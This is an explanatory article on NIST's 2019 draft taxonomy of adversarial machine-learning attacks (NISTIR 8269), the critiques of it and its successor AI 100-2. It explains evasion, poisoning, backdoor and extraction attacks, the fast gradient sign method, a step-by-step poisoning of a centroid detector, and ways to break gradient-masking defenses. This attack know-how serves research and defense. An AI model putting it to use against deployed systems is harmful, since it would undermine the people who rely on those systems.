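# NISTIR 8269: NIST's 2019 draft taxonomy of adversarial machine learning and its successors

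## Attacks on machine learning, and why NIST wanted common terms for them

Draft NISTIR 8269, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), is a 35-page report on attacks against machine-learning systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it for comment on 30 October 2019, never issued a final version, and withdrew it on 8 March 2023. The draft was the first version of the vocabulary for attacks on AI that NIST now maintains in AI 100-2, the report series that replaced the draft.

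Adversarial machine learning (AML) is the study of deliberate attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defenses against them. Design flaws and biased data can also make a model fail, but Tabassi and colleagues leave them out because they are unintentional.

### The basic attacks

A machine-learning model goes through two phases, training and deployment. During training, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit a set of examples. During deployment, also called testing or inference, the trained model handles new inputs. A spam filter, for instance, trains on messages that people have labeled as spam or legitimate, then sorts new mail. Many filters also retrain on recent mail, so anyone who can send an email may be able to influence the next round of training.

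Five kinds of attack come up throughout the literature:

- Evasion: the attacker alters an input to a trained model so that it gives a wrong output. A spammer replaces telltale words with rarer synonyms, and the filter lets the message through. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example.
- Poisoning: the attacker tampers with the training data, or with the model itself, so that the model learns something wrong. A spammer sends junk mail stuffed with everyday words, and the retrained filter starts to block ordinary letters.
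- Model extraction: the attacker sends inputs to a model and works out its parameters or structure from the answers. A competitor queries a paid prediction service until it can build its own copy.
- Model inversion: the attacker uses a model to reconstruct the sensitive data behind it. Attackers have recovered the stored face templates of people enrolled in biometric systems, as Biggio and Roli (2017) note in *Wild Patterns*, a survey of the field.
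- Membership inference: the attacker finds out whether a particular record was in the training data, often because the model is more confident about examples it trained on. An insurer queries a model that a clinic trained on its patients and learns that a certain applicant was one of them.

A backdoor attack is a form of poisoning in which the attacker plants a hidden pattern during training. The model behaves normally until that pattern appears in an input. Biggio and Roli reproduce an example in which a model classifies a stop sign carrying such a pattern as a speed-limit sign.

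Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. Biggio and Roli list four things an attacker may know: the training data, the features (the measurements a model takes as input), the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. In a white-box attack the attacker knows all four, so it is the right test of how badly a model can fail. A gray-box attacker knows some of them, typically the features and the type of algorithm. A black-box attacker can do little more than send inputs and read the outputs.

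Some authors call the black-box case "zero-knowledge", but Biggio and Roli point out that the attacker always knows something. For example, someone attacking a model that identifies animals in pictures can guess that it was trained on pictures of animals and that its features are pixels. An attacker needs some idea of the features to succeed. If a malware detector monitors what a program does when it runs, adding code that never runs will not change the result.

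An attacker who lacks the target model's parameters can train a substitute model on similar data or on the target's outputs. They can then prepare a white-box attack against the substitute and try the result on the target.

These attacks can damage any of three properties that security engineering traditionally protects: integrity (correct behavior), availability (a usable service) and confidentiality (secrecy). A spam filter loses integrity when it lets spam into the inbox, availability when it blocks so much legitimate mail that its owner switches it off, and confidentiality when an outsider can tell from its responses what kind of mail the owner receives. Evasion mainly attacks integrity, while extraction, inversion and membership inference attack confidentiality. Poisoning can attack integrity by causing one particular error, or availability by making the whole service collapse.

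### Evasion in numbers

The simplest model to attack is a linear classifier. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and outputs "yes" if the total is above zero. With weights (2, −3, 1) and input (0.5, 0.2, 0.1), the total is 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the output is "yes".

Suppose an attacker knows the weights and can change each feature by at most 0.1. They lower the features with positive weights and raise the one with a negative weight. The input becomes (0.4, 0.3, 0.0), the score becomes 0.8 − 0.9 + 0.0 = −0.1, and the answer changes to "no". The score dropped by 0.6, which is 0.1 times the combined size of the weights (2 + 3 + 1). No other change within the limit lowers it further.

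With more features, the attacker needs a smaller change to each. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general rule that if there are n features and the average weight has size m, a step of ε on every feature moves the score by ε × m × n. In the example, that is 0.1 × 2 × 3 = 0.6. A small image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and with the same average weight, a step of about 0.0004 per pixel would move the score by the same amount.

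A neural network has no single list of weights, so Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the weights with a gradient. Their fast gradient sign method adds this change to the input:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the input, y the correct answer, θ the network's parameters and J the cost, a measure of error that training is meant to reduce. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows whether raising each feature would raise or lower the cost. The attacker then moves every feature by ε in the direction that raises the cost. Backpropagation, which also computes gradients during training, computes ∇ₓJ quickly.

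Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, using a step of 0.25 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. The change is visible, but people can still read the digits easily. The error rate of a linear model that told 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. The method is exact for linear models, as in the example above. A neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

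They took this success as evidence that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. The attack works whether or not that explanation is right, and the explanation is in doubt. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

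### From spam filters to deep networks

Biggio and Roli date research on these attacks to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed closely by Lowd and Meek, showed that changing a few words in an email could get it past a linear spam filter while leaving it readable. The attacker changes the words with the largest weights first, which in the example above would mean starting with the second feature, whose weight is −3.

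Two years later a group at Berkeley tried to put the whole subject in order. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, classified attacks by three properties, and they developed the scheme further in *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010). Applied to a spam filter, it looks like this:

| Property | One class | The other class |
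|---|---|---|
| Influence | Causative: the attacker alters the training data | Exploratory: the attacker leaves training alone and sends inputs to the finished filter |
| Security violation | Integrity: spam gets through | Availability: the filter makes so many errors that nobody can use it |
| Specificity | Targeted: the attacker cares about one particular message | Indiscriminate: any message of a broad kind will do |

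The three choices are independent, which gives eight classes of attack. One of the group's examples is a causative attack on integrity. A spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends harmless mail that reads "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" Both messages use the same set of words, so a filter that treats words individually and has learned that the harmless message is legitimate will tend to let the spam through.

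The 2010 paper also reports an experiment on the opposite problem, legitimate mail that never arrives. Barreno and colleagues trained SpamBayes, a widely used filter, on about 1,000 messages. Attack messages containing the words of an English dictionary made up 1% of the training mail. The share of legitimate mail that the filter classified correctly fell from 97% to 66%. With a word list drawn from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, it fell to 47%, because that list included slang and misspellings found in real email.

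*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) added privacy to the scheme as a third kind of security violation, for attackers who want to learn something from a model without making it fail.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a deep network give a wrong label of their choosing. They altered a set of photographs so slightly that the differences were hard to see, and the image classifier AlexNet labeled every one an ostrich. They introduced the term "adversarial examples" for such images.

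The examples also carried over from one network to another. A smaller network misread 20.3% of the digits altered to fool the first, but none of the digits altered with stronger random noise. This transfer makes a substitute model useful to an attacker.

Szegedy and colleagues were trying to understand what networks learn, not studying security. Biggio's group, working on malware detection, developed a similar gradient-based attack at about the same time. Biggio and Roli complain that many later authors thought the field began with the deep-network result and rediscovered things that security researchers already knew. The 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues remains the usual reference point for work on neural networks. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) credits it with the first observation of the phenomenon.

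### Rival names for the same attacks

Because two research communities were studying these attacks, the same attack often had more than one name. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, a 2012 paper, cites the Berkeley division into causative and exploratory attacks but calls its own subject "poisoning". Five years later, Biggio and Roli described "poisoning" and "evasion" as the more common names for causative and exploratory attacks.

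The second of those pairs, "exploratory" and "evasion", is a poor match. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues described exploratory attacks as attempts to discover information about the learner, for example by probing it. By 2010 their definition centered on exploiting the learner's mistakes. Evasion fits only the later definition, so someone who reads "exploratory" as "evasion" overlooks model extraction, model inversion and membership inference. Tabassi and colleagues kept "exploratory" as the wider term, with evasion as one part of it.

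"Targeted" causes more trouble because it has two meanings. The Berkeley group calls an attack targeted if it aims at a particular input, while others use the word when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. Getting a model to misclassify one specific stop sign, no matter as what, is targeted only in the Berkeley sense, and getting it to classify every road sign as a speed limit is targeted only in the other sense. A company that asks a supplier to test for "targeted attacks" could therefore get either test. Biggio and Roli avoided this confusion by using a separate term, error specificity, for the choice of wrong answer.

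Other duplicate terms do less harm. A substitute model is also called a surrogate or auxiliary model, and a white-box attack is also called a perfect-knowledge attack. There were enough such synonyms that Tabassi and colleagues gave them a column in their glossary. The Berkeley group had offered "a common language" in 2010, but by 2019 its vocabulary was one of several.

### What NIST is, and what it could do about it

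NIST is an agency of the US Department of Commerce that develops measurements, tests and technical standards. Its Information Technology Laboratory, where Elham Tabassi worked, also writes security guidelines for federal computer systems other than national security systems. Her four co-authors were from the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit research organization. They worked at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which produces practical security guidance with industry.

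Even the term "adversarial machine learning" had no single definition. Huang and colleagues had defined it from the defender's side, as the study of learning methods that hold up against an opponent. The NCCoE's project page, *Artificial Intelligence*, defines it from the attacker's side, as extracting information from a system or manipulating its inputs to get a preferred result. The same page also gives the draft's broader description, which covers resistant algorithms, attackers' capabilities and the consequences of attacks.

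In February 2019, Executive Order 13859 directed NIST to plan how the government should take part in developing technical standards for "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" AI systems, according to NIST's list of AI mandates. The law firm Akin Gump's summary says the resulting plan called for long-term federal involvement in AI standards, better coordination among agencies and research on how to build trustworthiness into standards. A shared vocabulary for attacks fits that program well, but the order told NIST only to write a plan, and Tabassi and colleagues do not cite it. They present their work as groundwork for future standards and best practices in managing the security of machine learning.

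NISTIR stands for NIST Interagency or Internal Report, a series of technical reports. These reports can recommend terms but cannot require anyone to use them, so the 2019 definitions could come into common use only if researchers, companies and standards bodies chose to adopt them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Oprea and Vassilev, 2023), which replaced the 2019 draft and was itself a draft, states that NIST's practical guidance is voluntary and sets no legal standard.

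## The October 2019 draft: attacks, defenses and consequences

Elham Tabassi wrote the draft with Kevin Burns, Michael Hadjimichael, Andres Molina-Markham and Julian Sexton. Ten more people at MITRE and three academics, from Virginia Tech and the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, reviewed the text. The draft consists of a tree of categories and a glossary, both drawn from existing literature.

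Tabassi and colleagues searched for survey papers by keyword, reviewed more than a dozen works and kept the themes and terms that seemed most common. They relied mainly on five surveys:

- Akhtar and Mian (2018), *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, which covers image recognition in depth
- Biggio and Roli's history of the field
- Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues (2018), *Adversarial Attacks and Defences*, a general catalog
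- Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), *A survey on security threats and defensive techniques of machine learning*, another general catalog
- Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, a third general catalog, which they used in its 2018 version

Where definitions differed, Tabassi and her co-authors preferred the more recent, more general and more common one. But counting surveys can overstate agreement in a field, because survey authors borrow from each other. For example, Chakraborty and colleagues describe oracle attacks in almost the same words Papernot and colleagues had used two years earlier. Tabassi and her co-authors acknowledge that their sources overlap and often cite the same papers.

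### The link to risk assessment

The top level of the tree comes from SP 800-30, NIST's general guide to risk assessment. An organization that follows the guide identifies the threats it faces, its vulnerabilities, the harm that could result (the impact) and the likelihood of that harm. Tabassi and colleagues turned three of these into branches:

- Threats became attacks.
- Vulnerabilities became defenses, or the lack of them.
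- Impacts became consequences.

NISTIR 8269 does not estimate likelihoods or put numbers on consequences, and NIST expected risk to depend heavily on where an organization uses a model. Its taxonomy can therefore help a security team list what might go wrong, but not decide what to fix first.

Vulnerabilities correspond only loosely to defenses. A neural network's sensitivity to tiny changes in its input is a vulnerability whether or not a remedy exists, and the tree has no category for such weaknesses.

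Making consequences a separate branch was the draft's main departure from its sources. Papernot and colleagues, for instance, had treated violations of integrity or availability as goals of the attacker. Tabassi and colleagues made the change because consequences depend on the defenses as well as the attack, and may differ from what the attacker intended. For example, an attacker may want a classifier to read a stop sign as a speed limit sign, but if the defender smooths every image first, the classifier might still answer "stop", only with less confidence.

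The glossary does not follow this distinction. It defines an integrity violation as inducing an output or behavior "of the adversary's choosing", so the drop in confidence would not count.

### Attacks

The attack branch covers what the attacker targets, which technique they use and how much they know.

The draft groups attack targets by where they fall on the path of data through a system. In a self-driving car, a camera photographs a sign, software turns the photograph into pixel values, a model labels it and the car brakes. An attacker can interfere with the physical input or output, the digital representation or the model. The taxonomy then divides models by how they learn. Supervised learning uses labeled examples, unsupervised learning looks for structure in unlabeled data, and reinforcement learning uses rewards for actions. Most of the research concerned supervised image classifiers.

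Techniques depend on the phase. During training, an attacker has these options:

- Data access: they obtain training data and use it to build a substitute model.
- Indirect poisoning: they cannot reach the processed data, so they corrupt the raw data before processing.
- Data injection: they add new examples and leave the existing ones alone.
- Data manipulation: they change the labels or the inputs of existing examples.
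- Logic corruption: they tamper with the learning algorithm itself.

Injection, manipulation and logic corruption together make up "direct poisoning".

One of the draft's examples of injection is an attack on a centroid model, which raises an alarm when an input is too far from the average of recent data. According to Chakraborty and colleagues, when a new point x replaces an old point xᵢ in a window of n points, the center moves from c to c + (x − xᵢ)/n. For example, a detector might average the last 100 readings, all of them 0, and accept anything within 10 of the average. A reading of 15 would set off the alarm. The attacker first sends a reading of 10, which moves the average to 0.1 and the limit to 10.1. They then send 10.1, and keep sending readings at each new limit. If no other readings arrive in between, the detector accepts 15 after 41 steps.

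Changing labels at random takes more effort. Papernot and colleagues describe an experiment in which an attacker had to flip about 40% of the labels to degrade a two-class model. Starting with the examples the model classified most confidently reduced this to 30%. They also cite a theoretical limit, under which a learner that must keep its error rate to ε can tolerate tampering with at most a share ε/(1 + ε) of its training data. For an error rate of 10%, that share is about 9%.

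The draft calls deployment the testing phase and divides the techniques used in it into evasion and oracle attacks. Gradient-based evasion may take a single step, as in the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), or many steps. The draft's example of an iterative method is the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA), which gives finer control over which features change but takes more computing. Gradient-free methods usually need the model's confidence values.

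In an oracle attack, the attacker sends inputs to a model and studies the outputs. The tree lists extraction, inversion and membership inference as oracle attacks. An attacker can extract a simple model, such as a logistic regression, by solving equations. A logistic regression with d features has d weights and one constant, and each confidence value gives the attacker one equation, so d + 1 queries are enough.

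In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to learn whether a particular record was in the training set, which is how the draft's section on consequences describes it. Elsewhere, Tabassi and colleagues wrongly write that the attacker finds out whether a data point comes from "the same distribution" as the training data, a phrase that also appears in Chakraborty and colleagues' survey. A patient whom a clinic never treated can come from the same distribution as the clinic's patients without having a record in the training set.

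The draft uses the usual three levels of attacker knowledge (white-box, gray-box and black-box), though its black-box attacker may have samples of the training data. In the taxonomy tree, a white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including all its training data. The glossary requires a white-box attacker to know the training data only "in some cases". Someone who has a complete copy of a model but not its training data is therefore a gray-box attacker in the tree but can be a white-box attacker in the glossary. This situation is common because many companies publish models without the data.

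### Defenses

The tree sorts defenses by the phase of the attack they are meant to stop.

| Attack phase | Defense | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Data encryption | Keeps outsiders from reading the training data |
| Training | Data sanitization | Removes examples that raise the model's error rate |
| Training | Robust statistics | Limits how far poisoned examples can distort the model |
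| Testing | Adversarial training | Adds altered inputs, with correct labels, to the training data |
| Testing | Gradient masking | Trains the model so that small changes in the input barely change the output |
| Testing | Defensive distillation | Trains a second model on the first model's probabilities |
| Testing | Ensemble methods | Combine several models |
| Testing | Feature squeezing | Smooths the input, for example by using fewer colors |
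| Testing | Reformers | Push an input toward the closest training example |
| Testing | Differential privacy | Adds randomness so that outputs reveal almost nothing about any single record |
| Testing | Homomorphic encryption | Lets the model work on data that stays encrypted |

Tabassi and colleagues call the six defenses from adversarial training to reformers "robustness improvements". They warn that defenses often slow a system down or make it less accurate. Differential privacy reduces accuracy, and homomorphic encryption requires more computation and allows only certain arithmetic operations. No defense in the taxonomy addresses logic corruption, which Papernot's group considered very hard to defend against.

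Defensive distillation needs more explanation, partly because the draft describes it wrongly. A classifier computes a score z for each class and turns the scores into probabilities:

Fᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is a setting called the temperature. With two classes whose scores are 5 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 98% and 2%, while a temperature of 20 gives 55% and 45%. The defender trains one network at a high temperature, then trains a second on the softer probabilities the first produces instead of the original labels. The second network's output should vary more smoothly as the input changes.

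Tabassi and colleagues say the second model is smaller than the first. The original distillation technique was meant to compress large networks into smaller ones. But Chakraborty and colleagues explain that in the defensive version, the second network has the same architecture as the first.

### Consequences

The consequences branch uses the three traditional security properties, with privacy violations as a special case of confidentiality violations. Only integrity violations have grades. The four grades come from Chakraborty and colleagues, who had presented them as attackers' goals in order of increasing difficulty. Their example was a stop sign that a model reads as a "go" sign. The draft's glossary changes this to a speed limit sign:

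| Grade | Example |
|---|---|
| Confidence reduction | The model still reads the stop sign correctly but is less sure |
| Misclassification | The model reads the stop sign as anything else |
| Targeted misclassification | The model reads any image at all as a speed limit sign |
| Source-target misclassification | The model reads the stop sign as a speed limit sign |

Confidence reduction can do damage even when the model's answer doesn't change. Papernot and colleagues give the example of an intrusion detector that raises an alarm only above a certain confidence. An attacker who lowers the confidence below that level gets past the detector.

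The grades also help distinguish the two meanings of "targeted". In targeted misclassification the attacker chooses only the wrong answer, while in source-target misclassification the attacker chooses both the input and the wrong answer. If an attacker wants a particular sign misread but does not care what it is misread as, the result is plain misclassification.

An availability violation may involve the same wrong answers as an integrity violation, but it differs in degree because it makes the model unusable. A confidentiality violation is also a privacy violation if it reveals personal information.

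### Classifying one attack

Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. They can send images to the classifier and see its answers, but they know nothing else about it. They label a set of images with the classifier's answers, train a substitute model on them, use the substitute's gradients to work out how to alter the sign, and then show the altered sign to the real classifier. In the draft's terms, this is two attacks:

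| Branch | Querying the classifier | Showing it the altered sign |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The model (supervised learning) | The physical domain if the attacker puts stickers on the sign; the digital representation if they edit the image |
| Technique | Oracle attack | Evasion, gradient-based, in one step or many |
| Knowledge | Black box | Black box for the classifier, white box for the substitute |
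| Defenses | None that directly prevents copying | Robustness improvements |
| Consequence | Confidentiality violation | Integrity violation: source-target misclassification |

Most of the attack fits the draft's tree, but the querying is an oracle attack that doesn't clearly belong to any of the three kinds listed there. It is neither inversion nor membership inference, because the attacker is not after training data. It may not be extraction either, because extraction means recovering the model's parameters or structure, and a substitute can imitate the model's answers with a quite different structure. The draft's section on consequences mentions building a substitute separately from extraction, but the tree has no branch for it.

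Another problem is that the printed outline of the tree lists oracle attacks as a kind of evasion. Querying the model would then count as an evasion attack, even though the attacker is not yet trying to cause a wrong answer. The draft's prose and its diagram of the machine-learning pipeline put evasion and oracle attacks at the same level, which makes more sense.

The consequences in the draft also end with the model's wrong label. In SP 800-30, impact means harm to an organization, which here would be a car driving through a junction. Anyone using the taxonomy for a risk assessment has to add that harm themselves.

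### The glossary

The glossary has 104 numbered entries. Eight of them only point to another entry, and the rest give a definition and, where relevant, synonyms and references. These eight cross-references are the draft's most direct way of handling rival names. For example, "surrogate model" and "substitute model" both lead to "auxiliary model", so a reader who knows any of the three names can find the definition.

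The glossary needed more editing before a final version. It first defines gradient ascent as an algorithm "used to find a minimum of a function", which is gradient descent, but the next sentence correctly has it finding maxima of the model's error. The glossary also has two entries for the transferability of adversarial examples, under different names and with no link between them.

Tabassi and colleagues also broke their own rules for choosing terms. The rules exclude algorithms with published names and general machine-learning terms, but the list includes the algorithms FGSM, JSMA and the One Pixel Attack, and the general terms "inference", "regularization" and "generative model".

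The most serious omission is backdoors, which have neither an entry nor a branch in the tree. Researchers had published backdoor attacks by 2017, two years before the draft. The glossary's main definition of poisoning does not cover them well, because it describes an attempt to increase the number of misclassified inputs, and a model with a backdoor can perform normally on every input that lacks the hidden pattern. The closest entry is "error-specific poisoning attack", which covers specific types of misclassification.

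### Defenses that researchers had already broken

By October 2019, researchers had shown that two of the six robustness improvements did not hold up. Defensive distillation had reduced the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) then introduced three attacks that succeeded every time on both distilled and ordinary networks.

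The draft's definition of gradient masking combines two different techniques, making a model less sensitive to small changes and hiding the gradient that an attacker would follow. Hiding the gradient leaves the model just as fragile, so an attacker who finds another method can still exploit it.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how to find one. Some defenses clean up an image with a function g before passing it to the classifier f, and g has no usable gradient. Since g(x) is close to x, its derivative is roughly 1. The attacker can run the defense as normal, then ignore g when computing the gradient:

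∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇ₓ f(x), evaluated at g(x)

The result is slightly wrong at each step but good enough over many steps. When a defense relies on randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defenses from a leading 2018 conference, whose creators had presented them all as robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on hidden gradients. The attacks completely defeated six of those, leaving accuracies between 0% and 9%, and partially defeated the seventh. A form of adversarial training still classified 47% of altered images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

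Some of this was in the draft's own sources. Chakraborty and colleagues wrote that attackers could easily get around gradient hiding and distillation, and Biggio and Roli reported that distillation was vulnerable to attacks using substitute models. Akhtar and Mian mentioned Carlini and Wagner's result, and said they listed distillation separately from gradient masking only because distillation was so popular. The draft's tree also lists the two separately, although its glossary calls distillation a type of gradient masking.

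Tabassi and colleagues do warn that an attacker can defeat "various" robustness improvements by using stolen data or queries to train a substitute model that does not mask gradients or smooth its outputs, then preparing adversarial examples on it. In the stop-sign case, a classifier protected by distillation could fail this way. But the warning is too narrow, because Carlini and Wagner's new attacks worked on distilled networks directly. The draft cites neither their paper nor the 2018 one, and its glossary still describes distilled networks as "more resilient to adversarial samples". A company choosing a defense from the list could not have told that adversarial training had survived serious testing and distillation had not.

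The 2025 edition of AI 100-2, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, treats both as defenses that attackers have beaten. Of the three approaches it lists as having proved resilient, only adversarial training appears in the 2019 tree. Randomized smoothing runs the model on many copies of an input, each with random noise added, and takes the most common answer, which gives a provable guarantee against changes up to a certain size. Formal verification proves mathematically that no small change to an input will alter the answer, but it takes a lot of computing and is hard to apply to large networks. Adversarial training and randomized smoothing usually make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

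## Comments on the draft and the three years without a final version

NIST opened the draft for public comment from 30 October to 16 December 2019. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) gives a later closing date of 30 January 2020. NIST may have extended the deadline, since the most detailed public comments date from that January, but its announcement still gives the December date.

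In October 2020 Spring and colleagues wrote that the draft was being edited in response to the comments. In December the NCCoE still said on its website that it was reviewing them. NIST never published a final version, and in March 2023 it replaced the draft with a new one by Oprea and Vassilev.

NIST gave no reason for the delay on that website or in the withdrawal notice, which states only that the new draft supersedes the old one. Neither Oprea, of Northeastern University, nor Vassilev, of NIST, helped write the 2019 draft, so NIST may have started again instead of finishing the revision. The NCCoE's project page presents the 2019 draft as guidance without mentioning the withdrawal, so someone who starts there could adopt terms NIST has since dropped.

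The January comments came from April Galyardt, Jonathan Spring and Nathan VanHoudnos at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI). Spring worked in its CERT Coordination Center, which helps organizations handle reports of software flaws. In *Comments on NIST IR 8269*, they welcomed the draft but argued that it described machine learning as academics study it and missed much of what happens when organizations use it.

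### Security depends on a policy

The SEI group argued that a system can be secure only relative to a security policy, which sets out what the system must protect. Their example is a camera with a model that counts the people in each video frame. An optional logging feature saves a small picture of each person counted.

At a locked door, the policy requires everyone who enters to use a badge and a PIN. The camera helps catch people who slip in behind someone else, and the saved pictures help with audits. In a pharmacy, the same camera counts customers waiting in line so the chain can plan staffing. The policy there protects the count and the customers' identities, so logging must stay off.

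| Event | At the locked door | In the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| The model misses a person in a winter hat | Security violation: an intruder can get in | Accuracy problem: the count is wrong |
| Someone turns logging on | No violation: the pictures help with audits | Security violation: the pictures reveal who the customers are |

The wearer's intentions make no difference. In the pharmacy, even a hat designed to fool the model would only be a robustness problem.

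The 2019 draft by Tabassi and colleagues leads to different answers because it defines an attack as an action meant to make a learning system malfunction. By that definition, wearing the specially designed hat is an attack in both places, but wearing a hat only for warmth isn't an attack in either.

A company deciding what to fix needs to know what it is protecting, and the draft has no term for that. There is still a case for the draft's approach. Tabassi and colleagues wanted a taxonomy that applied across areas of use, and a researcher comparing two ways to fool a model doesn't need to know where a customer will install it. A policy also protects only what its writers thought to include, so the hat would be a security problem at the pharmacy chain too if the chain had required accurate counts.

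AI 100-2 did not make security policy its basis. It sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, as NIST's summary of the 2024 edition explains, and these goals are technical, such as disrupting a service. The SEI group had listed "adversary goals and objectives" among the terms missing from the draft, but they meant social or political goals, such as making money or winning acceptance among hackers. They took that definition from the Diamond Model, a method for analyzing intrusions.

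The policy-based view survived elsewhere. In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, a report on a July 2022 workshop, Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) define a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviors that lets someone violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". They also describe a version of the winter-hat problem, writing that it is hard to tell a worrying attack from behavior that people should expect, such as wearing sunglasses to make facial recognition harder.

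### What a deployed system adds

The draft divides the machine-learning pipeline into training and testing. The SEI group drew a longer pipeline with six sets of data:

- Raw data, as the sensors collect it
- Training data, after people have cleaned and labeled it
- A first test set, which shows whether the model works on new examples
- A second test set, which shows whether the software built around the model works
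- Operational data, which the deployed model handles
- Benchmark data, which shows whether the deployed system still works as intended

An attacker who can change the benchmark data can mislead the model's owner without touching the model. They can make a healthy model seem to be failing, so the owner wastes time and money on retraining, or make a failing model seem healthy, so the owner keeps trusting it.

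The draft has no label for either of these. The SEI group thought only the second lacked one and that the first would count as "confidence reduction", but the draft uses that term for the model's confidence in its answer, not people's confidence in the model.

They also listed sensors, data processing and monitoring tools as points of attack. The draft includes physical sensors and the digital representation of inputs among its targets, but it leaves out monitoring.

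Looking at the whole system can also reveal defenses. If someone tampers with a sensor, later processing of the data may cancel the effect. But secure parts can combine into an insecure system, and security engineers have no guaranteed way to prevent that.

Spring and colleagues took the argument further in their 2020 paper. The most popular attacker models in AML research allow only small changes to an input, because these are easier to analyze mathematically. On a real computer, permission to alter a file usually covers the whole file, so an attacker who can change an image file has little reason to stop at small changes. The limit is more plausible when something enforces it, such as a human guard who would notice anything odd.

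They also point out that vulnerabilities can appear without any change to a model. Stickers on stop signs became a security problem only when self-driving cars began to rely on image classifiers.

AI 100-2 sorts attacks by life-cycle stage, which brings it somewhat closer to the SEI group's view. For predictive AI, however, the two main stages are still training and deployment.

### Definitions built around classification

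The SEI group found that many of the draft's definitions did not cover attacks on regression models, which predict a number instead of a category. For example, an attacker might get a model to value a $300,000 house at $200,000, which is an error but not a misclassification.

The draft defines an indiscriminate attack as one that aims to cause misclassification of any sample, and its main definition of poisoning refers to the number of misclassified samples. Neither definition covers an attack that makes a clustering model sort unlabeled data into the wrong groups. The draft also calls ensemble learning "a classification method", although random forests, one of the most common ensemble methods, also work for regression.

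Defining adversarial examples only for classifiers would also restrict attack detectors to classifiers, because the draft defines an attack detector as a mechanism that detects adversarial examples.

The draft defines "adversarial example" more loosely than the SEI group's narrow reading suggests. The model only has to give "an incorrect answer", and the house valuation would count as one. The group's other objection is stronger. The definition requires a "worst-case" change to the input without saying how to measure "worst", and an attacker only needs a change that works.

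Tabassi and colleagues did address other kinds of learning. They note that an integrity violation can make a reinforcement-learning agent act unintelligently, and their glossary includes one attack on clustering and two on reinforcement learning. In the "strategically-timed attack" on reinforcement learning, the adversary interferes at only a few moments to avoid detection.

The SEI group wanted to keep the precise terms that researchers had developed for classifiers. They asked NIST to say which definitions applied to which kinds of system, so that researchers could see the gaps and users of other systems would not underestimate their risk.

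AI 100-2 sorts attacks partly by type of machine-learning method. It also broadens the definition of ensemble learning to cover combining the predictions of several models, much as the SEI group had proposed. The group may have influenced this change, but its definition was already the more common one.

### Clashes with NIST's own glossary

NIST maintains a searchable glossary of the cybersecurity terms in its publications. The SEI group listed 21 terms that the draft lacked, used differently or needed to clarify, and recommended definitions from NIST and other sources. These are some of the clashes:

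| Term | In the 2019 draft | In the definition SEI recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Someone who does harm or intends to | Someone who lacks authorization to access or modify information, or who works to defeat its protections |
| Attack | An action meant to make a learning system malfunction | An actual attempt to evade a system's protections and violate its security policy |
| Availability | Normal functions, including accuracy, quality and access | Timely and reliable access to information |
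| Integrity | An attacker violates it by inducing an output of their choosing | Protection of information against improper modification or destruction |
| Vulnerability | The types of defense in place, or the lack of them | A weakness that a threat could exploit |

The group preferred to define an adversary by authorization because a defender can know who has permission to do what but can only guess at intentions. It also warned about the term "poisoning", which security teams already used for DNS cache poisoning, an attack that plants false internet addresses in a server's memory.

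The two meanings of "integrity" differ especially widely. AML researchers treat a sticker that causes a car to misread a stop sign as a standard example of an integrity violation, but a security specialist could reasonably say that the system's data integrity is intact, because nobody has altered any stored information.

The SEI group acknowledged that cybersecurity has no single vocabulary either, and named five organizations with their own glossaries, including the International Organization for Standardization and the US military. They asked NIST to map the AML terms to its existing cybersecurity definitions so that the AML and cybersecurity communities could understand each other.

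AI 100-2 mostly kept the researchers' vocabulary, and NIST describes the terms in the 2024 edition as consistent with the AML literature. Availability is an exception. The latest edition (NIST, 2025) defines an attack on availability as interference with users' timely and reliable access to a service, which is close to the wording the SEI group had recommended. The similarity doesn't prove that the group influenced NIST, because "timely and reliable access" comes from a US federal statute that NIST's cybersecurity staff would have known.

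### Privacy and confidentiality

The SEI group also objected to the draft's treatment of privacy violations as a type of confidentiality violation, arguing that privacy is broader than secrecy. One of NIST's definitions ties privacy to federal law and agency policy, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes it as a right, and countries interpret it differently. They suggested that the draft might need a different word.

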